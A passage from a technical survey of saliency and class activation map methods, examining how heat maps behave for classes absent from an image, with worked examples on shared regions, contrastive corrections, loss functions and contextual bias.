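| Grad-CAM | person | 69.37 | 11.81 | 8.18 | 5.90 | 8.75 | 56.38† |
| RISE | bottle | 20.57 | 18.67† | 10.94 | 12.05 | 10.70 | 9.73 |
| RISE | car | 70.52 | 29.75 | 56.66† | 30.27 | 34.43 | 32.42 |
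| RISE | cat | 72.78 | 37.89 | 39.28 | 49.61† | 41.89 | 36.02 |
| RISE | dog | 58.00 | 19.64 | 20.34 | 23.72 | 45.12† | 22.83 |
| RISE | person | 69.37 | 56.06 | 53.39 | 47.33 | 54.81 | 63.52† |
| RTIS | bottle | 20.57 | 18.92† | 11.19 | 13.37 | 13.44 | 17.24 |
| RTIS | car | 70.52 | 41.25 | 67.02† | 40.69 | 31.87 | 54.31 |
| RTIS | cat | 72.78 | 45.84 | 36.27 | 72.62† | 59.21 | 54.16 |
| RTIS | dog | 58.00 | 41.37 | 34.76 | 57.59 | 61.22† | 58.76 |
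| RTIS | person | 69.37 | 64.71 | 54.41 | 43.42 | 61.55 | 73.59† |

For pictures of cats, the cat mask leaves a probability of 60.55% with the Explainer and 72.62% with RTIS, while the dog mask leaves 6.33% with the Explainer and 59.21% with RTIS. RTIS therefore looks better only if the cat mask is the only one tested. Averaged over all the wrong masks in the table, the probability is 5.8% for the Explainer, 6.5% for Grad-CAM, 31.2% for RISE and 41.8% for RTIS. RISE and RTIS seem to keep much of the main object whichever class the mask is for. The Explainer and RTIS share an architecture, so their difference comes from the loss and its settings.

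However, a map with a low figure isn't necessarily specific, because a nearly empty mask produces low figures too. Stalder and colleagues used the softmax for this test, and it gives each of the twenty classes 5% when their scores are all equal. The Explainer's 5.8% is close to that. Its training pushes the masks of unlabelled classes towards zero, so for most cat pictures the dog mask probably keeps very little of the image.

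An average can also hide a few bad masks. Suppose each dog mask either keeps nothing, which leaves 5%, or keeps as much of the cat as the cat mask does, which leaves 60.55%. The Explainer's average of 6.33% would then mean that about one dog mask in 40 covers the cat, and Grad-CAM's average would mean about one in ten. The real masks surely fall between these extremes, but masks like the one in the bottle photograph could be fairly common without raising the average much.

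The softmax may also explain why the Explainer's person mask leaves "bottle" with only 2.72% on bottle pictures, less than an even share. If the mask keeps a person, "person" takes most of the total probability and little remains for "bottle". The table would be easier to interpret if it also gave the probability of the class whose mask was used. For cat pictures behind the dog mask, a high probability for "dog" would mean that the mask had kept something dog-like, and a low one would suggest that it was empty.

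All four methods give their highest wrong-mask figure when the bottle mask is applied to pictures of people. This may be because bottle maps often include a hand or a face, but some of these pictures also contain a bottle, since the test doesn't exclude pictures with both classes. For RISE the result means little, because three of the four wrong masks leave more than 50% for people.

### Measuring how much two maps overlap

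Other tests compare the maps directly. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes one that uses the most and the least likely class for a picture:

$$\text{CS} = \operatorname{sim}\big(E_{c_{\max}},\, E_{c_{\min}}\big)$$

Here $E_c$ is the map for class $c$, and "sim" is a measure of similarity such as Pearson's correlation. A good method should give a low value. In a multi-label classifier the least likely class is nearly always absent, so this test covers maps for absent classes, which most evaluations omit.

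Correlation ignores the level and scale of the values, though. In the earlier rescaling example, the four-cell maps were 4, −4, −4, −4 for the absent bottle and 12, 4, −2, −2 for the person. Their correlation is 0.90, even though the classifier gives the bottle a probability of 4.7% and the person 88%. CAM uses different weights for each class, but both maps peak in the same cell. A high correlation is therefore a reason to check the unrescaled values before attributing the similarity to the method.

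The least likely class can also have a blank Grad-CAM map, which makes the correlation undefined. Comparing with a randomly chosen class should make this rarer and would better show how the method treats a typical absent class.

Williamson and colleagues made a harder comparison, between the two most likely classes. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and calculated the percentage of pixels the two sets shared. They called a method class-sensitive if the median overlap was significantly below 50%, although two random selections would overlap by about 5%. They tested five methods from the CAM family on four convolutional networks, with up to 1,000 correctly classified pictures for each network and dataset.

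On ImageNet, Grad-CAM met this lenient standard only with DenseNet. With ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the one-sided test gave a p-value of 1, so the overlap was mostly above 50%. Score-CAM, which weights feature maps by their effect on the class score, failed to meet the standard only with VGG-19. Williamson and colleagues describe many of the maps as nearly identical, but an overlap above 50% isn't enough to show that. The two most likely ImageNet classes are often similar animals or objects, and a good method could rightly mark the same pixels for both.

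The result also depended on the layer. For DenseNet, Williamson and colleagues first computed the maps from the last convolutional layer, where on average fewer than 20 feature maps were active for each class. When they moved to the normalisation layer just before pooling, where nearly all were active, Grad-CAM's p-value rose from below 0.0001 to 1. So it makes little sense to call Grad-CAM class-sensitive in general. Interpreting a bottle map requires testing the method on the same network and layer.

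### Subtracting what other classes share

Contrastive methods try to restore class sensitivity by removing evidence that a class shares with others. The method that Williamson and colleagues propose, also called CASE, starts from the gradient $\gamma_u$ of the score of class $u$ with respect to the last feature maps. It then takes the three classes that the classifier most often confuses with $u$, averages their gradients to get $\bar\gamma$, and subtracts the part of $\gamma_u$ that points in the same direction:

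$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. CASE then weights the feature maps using the remaining part of the gradient, whereas Grad-CAM uses the full gradient.

With this correction, the overlap between the two most likely classes was significantly below 50% on all four networks. To check whether the maps still marked pixels that mattered, Williamson and colleagues removed the brightest 5% and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On ConvNeXt it fell by 0.205 with CASE and 0.192 with Grad-CAM, which is not a significant difference. On VGG-19 it fell by 0.132 with CASE and 0.154 with LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM.

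These experiments used single-label classifiers, where the classes compete. In a multi-label classifier, two classes can both be correct and depend on the same pixels. Suppose three feature maps respond to wooden legs, backrests and table tops. The gradient for "chair" is (3, 2, 0) and the gradient for "dining table" is (3, 0, 2). If "dining table" is the only contrast class, the formula changes the gradient for "chair" to about (0.92, 2, −1.38). This cuts the weight for wooden legs by more than two thirds and makes the weight for table tops negative.

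But the legs raise the logits for both chair and table, and both objects may well have legs. The contrastive map shows why the picture might contain a chair rather than a table, whereas the classifier makes a separate prediction for each.

For an absent class, the subtraction may remove the evidence one is looking for. If the legs of a table raise the chair score in a picture without a chair, contrasting "chair" with "dining table" makes the legs fainter. The remaining map could then be weak everywhere and still look bright after rescaling. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps for residual gradients that were almost zero and found none. But their loosest threshold was one ten-thousandth of the original length, so a gradient that had lost 99% of its length would not have been counted. It is safer to show the ordinary and contrastive maps side by side.

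A map that shows only the highest-scoring class in each cell, like Karjauv's, contrasts the classes even more strictly. In the four-cell example, "person" scores higher than "bottle" in every cell (12 to 4 in the first), so the map would not show the bottle at all.

The choice of contrast class also matters. In *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained a separate classifier for every pair of VOC classes and drew Grad-CAM maps from each. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area that a map and the object's outline share, divided by the area they cover together. For bottles, the IoU was 0.40 when the other class was "chair", 0.39 with "person" and only 0.19 with "horse". A classifier can probably tell bottles from horses by the room around the bottle, but chairs and people are often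 found in the same rooms, so it has to use the bottle itself. These maps come from different classifiers, however, whereas changing the contrast class in CASE alters only the map.

### When the text names an object that is not there

With vision-language models such as CLIP, one can easily draw a heat map for any phrase, including phrases that name objects absent from the picture. CLIP converts the picture and the phrase into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how closely they point in the same direction.

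Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, tested such maps on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. For each picture, they drew one map for the name of an object in it and one for the name of an absent object. They used CLIP, the similar model SigLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.

They explain the problem with a short derivation. Suppose that the map $V_c$ depends linearly on the text embedding of $c$ and that all embeddings have length 1. If $A$ is in the picture and $B$ is not, one can split $B$'s embedding into a part along $A$'s and a remainder at right angles to it, so that

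$$V_B = \cos(\theta_{AB})\,V_A + V_{B\perp A}$$

where $\theta_{AB}$ is the angle between the two embeddings and $V_{B\perp A}$ is the map for the remainder. The names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes have an average cosine of 0.59, and no pair reaches zero. On this account, a map for "sheep" in a picture of a dog contains about 0.59 times the dog map if the two names are typical.

This shows that the maps share a component, but the sheep map need not be bright on the dog. If the dog map has a value of 10 in some cell, the first term contributes 5.9 to the sheep map, and the remainder can cancel it with −5.9. The same split works for the final-layer weights behind an ordinary CAM, and CAMs for different classes can still differ a great deal. Experiments are needed to determine whether the remainder cancels the shared part.

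Both IoU columns in the table below compare the map with the outline of the object in the picture. The last two columns measure how reliably the map for the present object ranks above the map for the absent one, with 50 as chance. All figures are percentages.

| Heat map | Model | IoU, present name | IoU, absent name | Ranking | Ranking after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | CLIP | 58.7 | 40.9 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
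| LeGrad | SigLIP | 49.5 | 37.3 | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| CheferCAM | CLIP | 48.7 | 44.9 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| CheferCAM | SigLIP | 37.7 | 36.7 | 55.5 | 62.6 |
| AttentionCAM | CLIP | 40.1 | 33.3 | 52.7 | 67.7 |
| AttentionCAM | SigLIP | 50.0 | 40.0 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| Grad-CAM | CLIP | 44.7 | 33.8 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| Grad-CAM | SigLIP | 38.7 | 34.8 | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 65.7 | 59.5 | 83.1 | 85.5 |

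With DAAM, which averages the generator's attention to a word, the map for an absent object fits the pictured object almost as well as the pictured object's own map does. CheferCAM on SigLIP hardly distinguishes the absent object's name from the pictured one's. It would help to know the IoU of a map made without the text, because any map concentrated in the middle of the picture will overlap the object somewhat.

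Bilgiç and colleagues also use a contrastive correction, which removes from the text embedding whatever it shares with a list of related concepts. The main version of the list, written by a language model, has 40 entries, including lookalikes and things that often appear in the same scene. On average, the correction raised the ranking score from 70.7 to 75.5 and the IoU for present objects from 48.2 to 51.6. The IoU for absent objects, which measures how much their maps overlap the wrong object, barely changed, from 40.1 to 40.3. Bilgiç and colleagues write that the method suppresses false signals. It does in some of their example pictures, but not on average over the whole test.

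Some maps do stay blank when they should. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) uses CLIP with a learned set of concepts. For one kind of bird, the map for "a blue gray body" pointed to the bird in 96.7% of the pictures, while the map for "a red face", which these birds lack, had almost no overlap with the bird. This is only one pair of concepts, and a red face is easier to rule out on a blue-grey bird than a sheep is in a picture of a dog.

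Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, changed the picture as well as the name. They built 3,673 pairs of pictures in which an image editor replaced one object with a similar one, such as an elephant with a giraffe, and kept the surroundings. They then prompted segmentation models, which outline whatever a text describes, to outline the object missing from the picture. The outline is the model's output, so a wrong outline is the model's error, whereas a heat map can be bright even when CLIP gives the phrase a low score.

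To measure the errors, they divided the wrong outline $\hat M$ into the part $C$ that lies on the other object $M$ and the part $N$ that lies elsewhere:

$$\text{CMS} = \frac{\alpha|C| + |N|}{\alpha|M|}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The score is 0 if the model outlines nothing and 1 if it outlines exactly the other object. LISA-7B scored 0.31 when Li and colleagues asked for an object missing from the original picture, such as a giraffe in a picture of an elephant. It scored 0.73 when they asked for the original object, such as the elephant, in the edited picture. Eight of the nine models did worse on the edited pictures when the text described objects plainly, and all nine did worse when it described them indirectly, for example by their use.

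Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the surroundings, which still suit the original object after the edit. Traces left by the image editor might also contribute. They trained their own model on such pairs to outline nothing when the object is absent, and it reduced the two scores to 0.11 and 0.40.

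## Objects that resemble the absent class, and regions claimed by several classes

A saliency method that responds well to the class name can still highlight a horse in the map for "cow", because horses and cows look alike. An ambiguous cue is a visible feature, such as four brown legs, that fits both an object in the image and an absent class. A shared region is an area of the image that the maps of two or more classes highlight. Because a shared region is a property of the maps, it may disappear with another classifier or saliency method, even though the ambiguous cue is still in the image.

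### Cues in the picture and regions in the maps

VOC-2007 has a class for bottles but none for vases. A vase that raises the bottle score is an ambiguous cue, but it need not create a shared region, because no other class on the list fits a vase. Classes can also share a region without any resemblance. Where a cyclist's leg covers part of the bicycle, the person and bicycle maps may both be bright. In a 14 by 14 map of a 224 by 224 picture, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels and also responds to a larger area around them, so a single cell can hold evidence for both the leg and the wheel. Context also causes shared regions, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025) treats it as a separate problem, because a CAM often fails to distinguish an object from the background that usually accompanies it.

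Splitting a CAM cell's value into the contributions of its feature maps can show what the classes share. In this invented example, each contribution is a feature map's value times its weight for the class.

| Cell | Feature map and value | One class | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| on a horse | legs, 4 | horse: 4 × 2 = 8 | cow: 4 × 2 = 8 |
| on a horse | mane, 3 | horse: 3 × 3 = 9 | cow: 3 × −1 = −3 |
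| on a cyclist | trouser leg, 3 | person: 3 × 3 = 9 | bicycle: 3 × 0 = 0 |
| on a cyclist | spokes, 4 | person: 4 × 0 = 0 | bicycle: 4 × 2 = 8 |

The cell on the horse has a value of 17 for "horse" and 5 for "cow", and the cell on the cyclist has 9 for "person" and 8 for "bicycle", so both are shared regions. On the horse, the legs raise both scores, while on the cyclist each class has its own evidence. Real feature maps rarely have such clear meanings. The breakdown also can't separate resemblance from context, since a feature map for grass could raise the cow score just as the legs do. Both the animals and their surroundings may have contributed to the strong cow mask in the photograph of sheep.

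Meng and colleagues measure which classes a classifier mixes up. They take all pictures of class $i$ and add up the probabilities that the classifier gives to class $j$:

$$B_{ij} = \sum_k v_{ik}(j)$$

where $v_{ik}(j)$ is the probability of class $j$ for the $k$-th picture of class $i$. By this measure, "car" and "train" are among the classes most similar to "bus". A multi-label version would have to leave out pictures that contain both classes, and a high value could still come from a common setting such as a street.

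In Meng and colleagues' results, the bus map's overlap with the bus's outline (IoU) was 0.55 when buses were compared with cars, the highest of all nineteen comparisons, and 0.43 when they were compared with trains, the second lowest. This suggests that the two comparisons highlight different regions, although the researchers expected them to highlight the same one. Two classes can therefore both resemble a third without sharing the same features with it.

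### How each loss treats the wrong class

To support their view that binary cross-entropy causes shared regions, Chen and colleagues compare its gradient with that of the softmax cross-entropy. For the logit $z_k$ of class $k$, with label $y_k$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{sigmoid}}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\sigma(z_k) - y_k}{K}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{softmax}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

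A negative gradient means that training raises the logit. Take a picture of a horse and a classifier with three classes:

| Class | Label | Logit | Softmax gradient | Sigmoid gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 1 | 2.0 | −0.380 | −0.040 |
| cow | 0 | 1.5 | +0.376 | +0.273 |
| person | 0 | −3.0 | +0.004 | +0.016 |

The softmax gradients add up to zero, so training raises "horse" and lowers the other two classes by the same total amount, with nearly all of the decrease in "cow". Each sigmoid gradient depends only on that class's own logit and label. If the horse logit were 5.0, the softmax gradient for "cow" would fall to 0.03, because the horse logit would already be much higher than the cow logit, but the sigmoid gradient would stay at 0.273. Under the sigmoid loss, only its own negative label lowers "cow", so the gradient for "cow" would be zero if the loss skipped unlabelled classes.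 The softmax loss would still lower "cow" as it raised "horse".

Binary cross-entropy therefore doesn't reward a high cow score on a picture of a horse, and in this example it keeps lowering the score for longer than the softmax does. The two losses also favour different kinds of evidence. Suppose the legs raise the horse and cow logits equally. A stronger response to legs then changes the loss at a rate equal to the sum of the two gradients, which is −0.004 for the softmax and +0.233 for the sigmoid. The softmax loss hardly changes with the legs, so only features that separate the two animals, such as the mane, can reduce it much. Weakening the response to legs reduces the sigmoid loss, even though it lowers the horse score too.

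Across the whole training set, legs help distinguish horses and cows from buses and bottles, so a leg feature can keep a positive weight for both animals. The same is true in a softmax classifier, which also has to rule out buses. The competition between classes in softmax may therefore reduce feature sharing, but won't necessarily remove it.

Chen and colleagues make a similar argument with two classes, a correct one and a wrong one. If both logits are around 10, as they observed for similar animals, the softmax gradients are both 0.5 in size. The sigmoid gradient is also 0.5 for the wrong class but almost zero for the correct one. If both logits are around −10, the sigmoid gradient is 0.5 for the correct class and almost zero for the wrong one. In these confusing cases, the softmax loss therefore acts on both classes, while the sigmoid loss acts mostly on one.

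They also recorded the gradients of real classifiers and found that they changed faster with softmax, which they take as a sign of more active and efficient learning. This finding fits their explanation, but it isn't evidence about which regions the maps highlight.

### Horses, sheep, cows, elephants and bears

To see how the choice of loss affects the maps, Chen and colleagues selected COCO-2014 pictures with a single label, for which both losses make sense. They trained one classifier with each loss on all 80 classes, then another pair on just five classes (horse, sheep, cow, elephant and bear), which they call "hoofed animals". For the second pair, each picture had to contain exactly one of the five classes but could also contain other objects, so a horse with a rider was labelled "horse". This gave about 6,400 training pictures and 3,001 validation pictures.

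With 80 classes, the two losses produced equally good classifiers, but the softmax classifier's CAMs matched the objects' outlines better. This advantage was nearly as large on validation pictures as on training pictures. With the five animals, the sigmoid classifier also classified worse, and the difference in map quality was especially large.

The 80-class result shows that two equally accurate classifiers can have different maps. The larger difference for similar animals supports the explanation based on competition. However, the experiment doesn't show that the sigmoid classifier's cow map highlights horses, because the score for a picture of a horse depends only on the horse map. That map can score lower because it misses part of the horse or extends onto the grass or the rider. A more direct test would compute the cow map for the same pictures and measure how much of the horse it covers.

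### A softmax for one region at a time

Even if competition produces better maps, training with a softmax can lower the logit of a class that is in the picture when the picture contains several classes. Suppose the picture in the example shows a horse and a cow. Softmax labels must add up to one, so each of the two classes gets a label of ½. The probability of "horse" is 0.62, so the gradient on its logit is 0.62 − 0.5 = +0.12, and training lowers that logit.

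Chen and colleagues tried this on VOC 2012 and COCO-2014, and the maps got worse. Using the softmax only on single-label pictures, and binary cross-entropy on the rest, helped slightly. The table gives the mean IoU over all classes, in percent, on training pictures.

| Training | VOC 2012 | COCO-2014 |
|---|---|---|
| binary cross-entropy only | 48.8 | 33.1 |
| softmax only | 44.6 | 27.9 |
| softmax for single-label pictures, binary cross-entropy for the rest | 49.4 | 33.4 |
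| ReCAM | 54.8 | 34.6 |

The last row is their own method, ReCAM, which applies the softmax only after separating the classes by region. It starts from a classifier trained with binary cross-entropy. For each labelled class $k$, it computes the CAM, scales it to values between 0 and 1, and multiplies all the feature maps $f$ by the result $M_k$. A second final layer then has to name the class from what remains:

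$$f_k = M_k \otimes f, \qquad z'_k = \text{FC}_2\big(\text{GAP}(f_k)\big)$$

GAP is the average pooling, $\text{FC}_2$ is the second final layer, and $z'_k$ is a full list of logits for the region of class $k$. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{bce}} - \frac{\lambda}{|Y|}\sum_{k \in Y} \log \frac{e^{z'_k[k]}}{\sum_j e^{z'_k[j]}}$$

where $Y$ is the set of labelled classes and $\lambda$ is 1 for VOC and 0.1 for COCO.

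In a photograph labelled "horse" and "person", the horse CAM keeps mostly features of the horse. The second layer is trained with a softmax loss to classify these features as "horse", which also lowers the probability of "cow". It is then trained to classify the region in the person CAM as "person". Because each region is classified separately, the two labels don't have to split the probability in a single prediction. The softmax loss also changes the earlier layers, which the original final layer uses too. Training keeps the binary cross-entropy loss because the original layer still has to produce good regions.

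This answers the objection about several true classes, but only partly the one about legitimate sharing. If the horse CAM includes the rider's leg, the second layer is still trained to predict "horse" from features that include the leg, which lowers the "person" score for those features. This is desirable for outlining objects, where each pixel gets one class, but more doubtful for explaining a classifier, since one cell may be real evidence for both classes. ReCAM can also miss the boundary between objects. Chen and colleagues show a case where neither it nor the ordinary CAM properly separates a dog from human hands.

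The improvement carried over when Chen and colleagues refined the maps with IRN, which spreads a map to similar neighbouring pixels and stops at likely edges. The mean IoU rose from 66.3 to 70.9 on VOC and from 42.4 to 44.1 on COCO. The gains were much smaller on COCO even though it has more pictures with several classes, where competition ought to help more. They suspect that the second layer learned poorly on COCO because its input features were poor.

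Their pixel counts give a better idea of what improved. The figures below are in millions of pixels for the maps before refinement.

| Pixels | VOC, CAM | VOC, ReCAM | COCO, CAM | COCO, ReCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct object | 205 | 209 | 16,900 | 17,200 |
| object missed | 23.3 | 16.5 | 2,760 | 2,600 |
| background marked as object | 20.2 | 22.5 | 3,160 | 3,030 |
| object marked as another class | 1.86 | 2.08 | 794 | 745 |

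On VOC, ReCAM mainly reduces the number of missed object pixels, by 29%. The number of pixels with the wrong object class was small to begin with and rose slightly. A higher threshold reduced it to 1.80 million, but the maps then missed 20.9 million object pixels and the mean IoU fell from 54.8 to 53.8. On COCO, all three kinds of error fell by around 4% to 6%. ReCAM improves the maps, but these results give little support to the idea that it does so mainly by stopping one class's map from covering another class's pixels.

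### No maps for absent classes

None of these counts includes a cow map for a picture without a cow. Chen and colleagues work on weakly supervised segmentation, which uses image-level labels to produce outlines and then trains a segmentation model on those outlines. The labels already list the classes in each training picture, so the method doesn't need maps for any other class. In pictures without cows, a classifier could highlight every horse in its cow map without lowering its score on these benchmarks.

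ReCAM might well improve maps for absent classes, because the softmax lowers the "cow" score on the region of the horse. But a softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the second layer could give "cow" a high logit on the horse as long as it gave "horse" a higher one. The rescaled cow map would then still be bright.

The version of ReCAM that did best on VOC multiplies the weights of the two final layers, so two negative weights produce a positive one. If the feature map for manes has a weight of −1 for "cow" in one layer and −2 in the other, the product is +2, and the mane brightens the cow map. This can also happen with a labelled class, but a picture of a horse probably activates many more features that count against "cow" than a picture of a cow does. The version that did best on COCO avoids this problem because it uses only the original layer's weights.

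ReCAM also changes the classifier's weights, so its maps can't explain why the original classifier gave "cow" a high probability on a particular picture. Contrastive attribution leaves the classifier unchanged.

A map can show less of an object when the competing class is similar. In Meng and colleagues' pair classifiers, the cow map had an IoU of 0.47 when the other class was "bird" but only 0.34 when it was "horse". A cow's body and legs are enough to rule out a bird, but ruling out a horse probably takes smaller details. Grad-CAM maps from a single classifier with all twenty classes had an average IoU of 0.27, and averaging the maps from all nineteen pairs raised this to 0.35. Meng and colleagues explain that in the single classifier, a region has to distinguish the class from all the others at once, which leaves only a small part of the object.

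This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who argue that competition makes the maps more complete. But they changed the loss and kept the classes the same, whereas Meng and colleagues changed how many classes competed. Competition may lead a classifier to find more features that are specific to a class, while each additional lookalike class leaves fewer such features to find. A map that shows only the distinguishing details could, like a contrastive map, hide the cue that raised an absent class's score.

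### When classes exclude each other

In some tasks, two classes can never share a pixel. The core of a brain tumour and the swelling around it, called edema, lie next to each other, but annotators give each pixel at most one of the two labels. Kumar, Dhamale and Sundaresan (2026), in *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging*, train a model to outline such lesions from image-level labels, and they penalise class maps that overlap:

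$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\sum_{c \neq c'} \log\big(1 - \cos(v_c, v_{c'})\big)$$

Here $v_c$ is a simplified version of the scan multiplied by the map of class $c$ and written as a list of pixel values. The penalty for a pair of classes is 2.30 if their lists have a cosine of 0.9, and 0.11 if the cosine is 0.1. This penalty supplements a term that separates each class from the background. A third term, the agreement term, compares the brightest class map at each pixel with a map of all lesions from a separate classifier.

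The table shows the Dice coefficients as the terms were added one at a time. A Dice coefficient is twice the overlap of two areas divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 is a perfect match. The tumour results are from MRI scans, and the other four columns are types of bleeding on CT scans.

| Loss | Tumour core | Edema | Epidural | Intraparenchymal | Intraventricular | Subdural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
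| background term | 0.739 | 0.716 | 0.596 | 0.622 | 0.530 | 0.678 |
| with overlap penalty | 0.745 | 0.698 | 0.608 | 0.576 | 0.541 | 0.692 |
| with overlap penalty and agreement | 0.766 | 0.745 | 0.623 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 0.704 |

The overlap penalty improved four scores slightly and lowered the other two. Two maps can avoid overlapping by shrinking, and Kumar and colleagues point out that the penalty sets no lower limit on their brightness. The agreement term counters this by requiring at least one class's map to be bright wherever there is a lesion. Even with all three terms, the score for intraparenchymal bleeding stayed just below its starting value.

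The map of all lesions made a larger difference than the penalty. When Kumar and colleagues stopped using that map to guide the class maps, the edema score fell from 0.745 to 0.590. They also tested ReCAM on the tumour scans, where it scored 0.637 for the core and 0.428 for edema, compared with 0.623 and 0.336 for Grad-CAM. Competition through a softmax therefore helped here too, but much less than the full method.

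When classes are exclusive, the map for one class can also depend on which other classes are included. A model for intraparenchymal and subdural bleeding scored 0.673 on the first and 0.638 on the second. After Kumar and colleagues added intraventricular bleeding, the scores were 0.593 and 0.717. They attribute the subdural gain to the overlap penalty. The results varied a great deal from scan to scan, so this comparison needs some caution. But such a dependence would be a strange property for an explanation, because whether a region counts as evidence for one condition shouldn't depend on whether a third is included.

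Kumar and colleagues consider absent classes only to remove their maps, blanking the map of any class whose probability is below a threshold. This prevents spurious outlines when the classifier correctly rejects a class, but not when it falsely predicts one. With a threshold of 50%, the map for the bottle that VGG-16 predicted with 60% probability would remain.

*Efficient SAM3 Adaptation for Multi-Class Semantic Segmentation via Dense Competitive Representations* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports shared regions in a much newer model, SAM 3. This model outlines whatever a short noun phrase describes, and it computes each outline separately. Given the prompts "tree" and "plant", it produced high values for both on the same pixels. In the paper's adapted version, the classes compete for every pixel through a softmax. On ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, the mean IoU rose from 46.5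 to 68.7.

Not all of this gain is due to competition, because Liao and colleagues also changed how the model combines text and images. Without a module that adapts the class names to the picture, their version scored 61.4, compared with 61.3 for Mask2Former, an older segmentation method, with the same image encoder. They also kept a separate sigmoid score for whether each class is in the picture, because competition between pixels alone can still produce false positives where something resembles the class. Training with this score raised the mean IoU from 67.3 to 68.7.

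Competition between classes also works only when the list includes a class that fits the object better. It can correct a cow score on a horse because "horse" is one of the twenty VOC classes, but a vase mistaken for a bottle has no "vase" class to be assigned to. Liao and colleagues deal with unlisted objects by adding a background class that the model learns during training. On LoveDA, a remote-sensing dataset, this gave a mean IoU of 66.5, compared with 59.5 when they used the word "background" as the class name. They warn that competition may make the model worse at recognising concepts it has not seen in training. If the object that misled VGG-16 in the bottle photograph belongs to none of the twenty classes, competition among those classes would not have removed the mistake, though a learned background class might have.

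## Context: when a companion object stands in for the absent one

Railway tracks can raise a classifier's score for "train" even though they look nothing like a train. This is contextual bias, which means the classifier has learned to base a class's score partly on the objects or scenery that usually accompany it. A horse can raise the cow score because the two animals share visible features, whereas tracks raise the train score because they often appear in the same photographs as trains. If nearly every training picture labelled "train" shows both a train and tracks, a classifier can lower its loss by responding to either.

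### Train tracks and the water around a boat

*What You See is What You Classify* shows maps from six methods for the same photographs. In a picture of a train, all six also highlight the tracks. Stalder and colleagues attribute this to the training images, in which most trains are on tracks. The agreement is fairly good evidence that the classifier responds to tracks, because several of the methods work so differently that they are unlikely to share a flaw.

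In an image of a boat, Grad-CAM highlights only the water, iGOS++ (another method that searches for a mask) highlights mostly the boat, and the Explainer highlights parts of both. All three explain the same VGG-16, so the differences come from the methods, and we can't tell from these maps how much the water affects the score. If the boat and the water are each enough for a high score, a search for a small sufficient region can return one and leave out the other.

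In a picture of a horse, the Explainer's mask also covers some bars below the animal, while Grad-CAM, RISE, extremal perturbations and iGOS++ mainly highlight the horse. So the bars are more likely something the Explainer learned than something the classifier uses.

All three photographs contain the object. To see how the same dependence would affect a picture of empty tracks, suppose the logit for "train" is the sum of a bias of −2, 4 if there is a train, and 1.5 if there are tracks.

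| Picture | Logit for "train" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| train on tracks | 3.5 | 97% |
| train, tracks out of view | 2.0 | 88% |
| tracks, no train | −0.5 | 38% |
| neither | −2.0 | 12% |

In the image of empty tracks, only the cells on the tracks are positive in the class activation map. Rescaling the map to its own maximum makes them fully bright, although they might have looked faint next to a train. With a cut-off at 50%, the classifier still doesn't predict a train. If tracks added 2.5 to the train score instead of 1.5, the probability would be 62%, and the classifier would wrongly predict a train, with a map that highlighted the tracks.

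Real networks don't simply add up separate contributions from each object in an image, so the response to tracks may depend on whether a train is standing on them. A map that includes the tracks in a picture of a train is therefore only a reason to test the network on pictures of empty tracks.

### Skis with and without a skier

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) studied contextual bias in multi-label classifiers in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*. Their main dataset was COCO-Stuff, which adds classes such as road and snow to the 80 object classes of COCO. Of its 2,209 training images with skis, 2,180 include a person and 29 do not, so a classifier has very few examples from which to learn what skis look like on their own. The 2020 paper gives 2,209 as the number with a person. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found the error when they repeated the study in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object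 by Its Context*, and Singh and colleagues confirmed the correction.

To find the classes with the strongest dependence, Singh and colleagues calculate a bias score. Let $I_b$ be the set of images that contain class $b$, $I_z$ the set that contain a possible companion $z$, and $\hat p(i,b)$ the classifier's probability of $b$ on image $i$. Then

$$\text{bias}(b,z) = \frac{\dfrac{1}{|I_b \cap I_z|}\displaystyle\sum_{i \in I_b \cap I_z} \hat p(i,b)}{\dfrac{1}{|I_b \setminus I_z|}\displaystyle\sum_{i \in I_b \setminus I_z} \hat p(i,b)}$$

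For skis and a person, the score is the average probability of "skis" on images of skis with a person, divided by the average on images of skis without one. The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the training images and calculated the scores on the rest. For each class, they considered only companions that appear in at least 20% of its images and chose the one with the highest score. They then kept the twenty pairs with the highest scores.

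The score is 1.76 for cups with dining tables, 2.28 for skis with people, 7.36 for skateboards with people and 339 for baseball gloves with people. Kim and colleagues got mostly similar pairs, and 18 of their twenty biased classes matched the original, but some of their scores were very different. They got 31 for baseball gloves and 1.26 for tennis rackets with people, compared with 339 and 4.15 in the original.

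The size of the larger scores means little because it can depend on a handful of images. Only 19 training images show a baseball glove without a person, so the held-out fifth would contain about four of them. A score of 339 requires an average probability below 0.3% on those images. If the classifier had given one of the four gloves a probability of 50%, the score could not have been higher than 8.

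### Two attempts to weaken the link

Singh and colleagues propose two ways to train a classifier that depends less on the companion. One penalises overlap between the class activation maps of the two classes in images that contain both:

$$L_O = \sum_{i \in I_b \cap I_c} \text{CAM}(i,b) \odot \text{CAM}(i,c)$$

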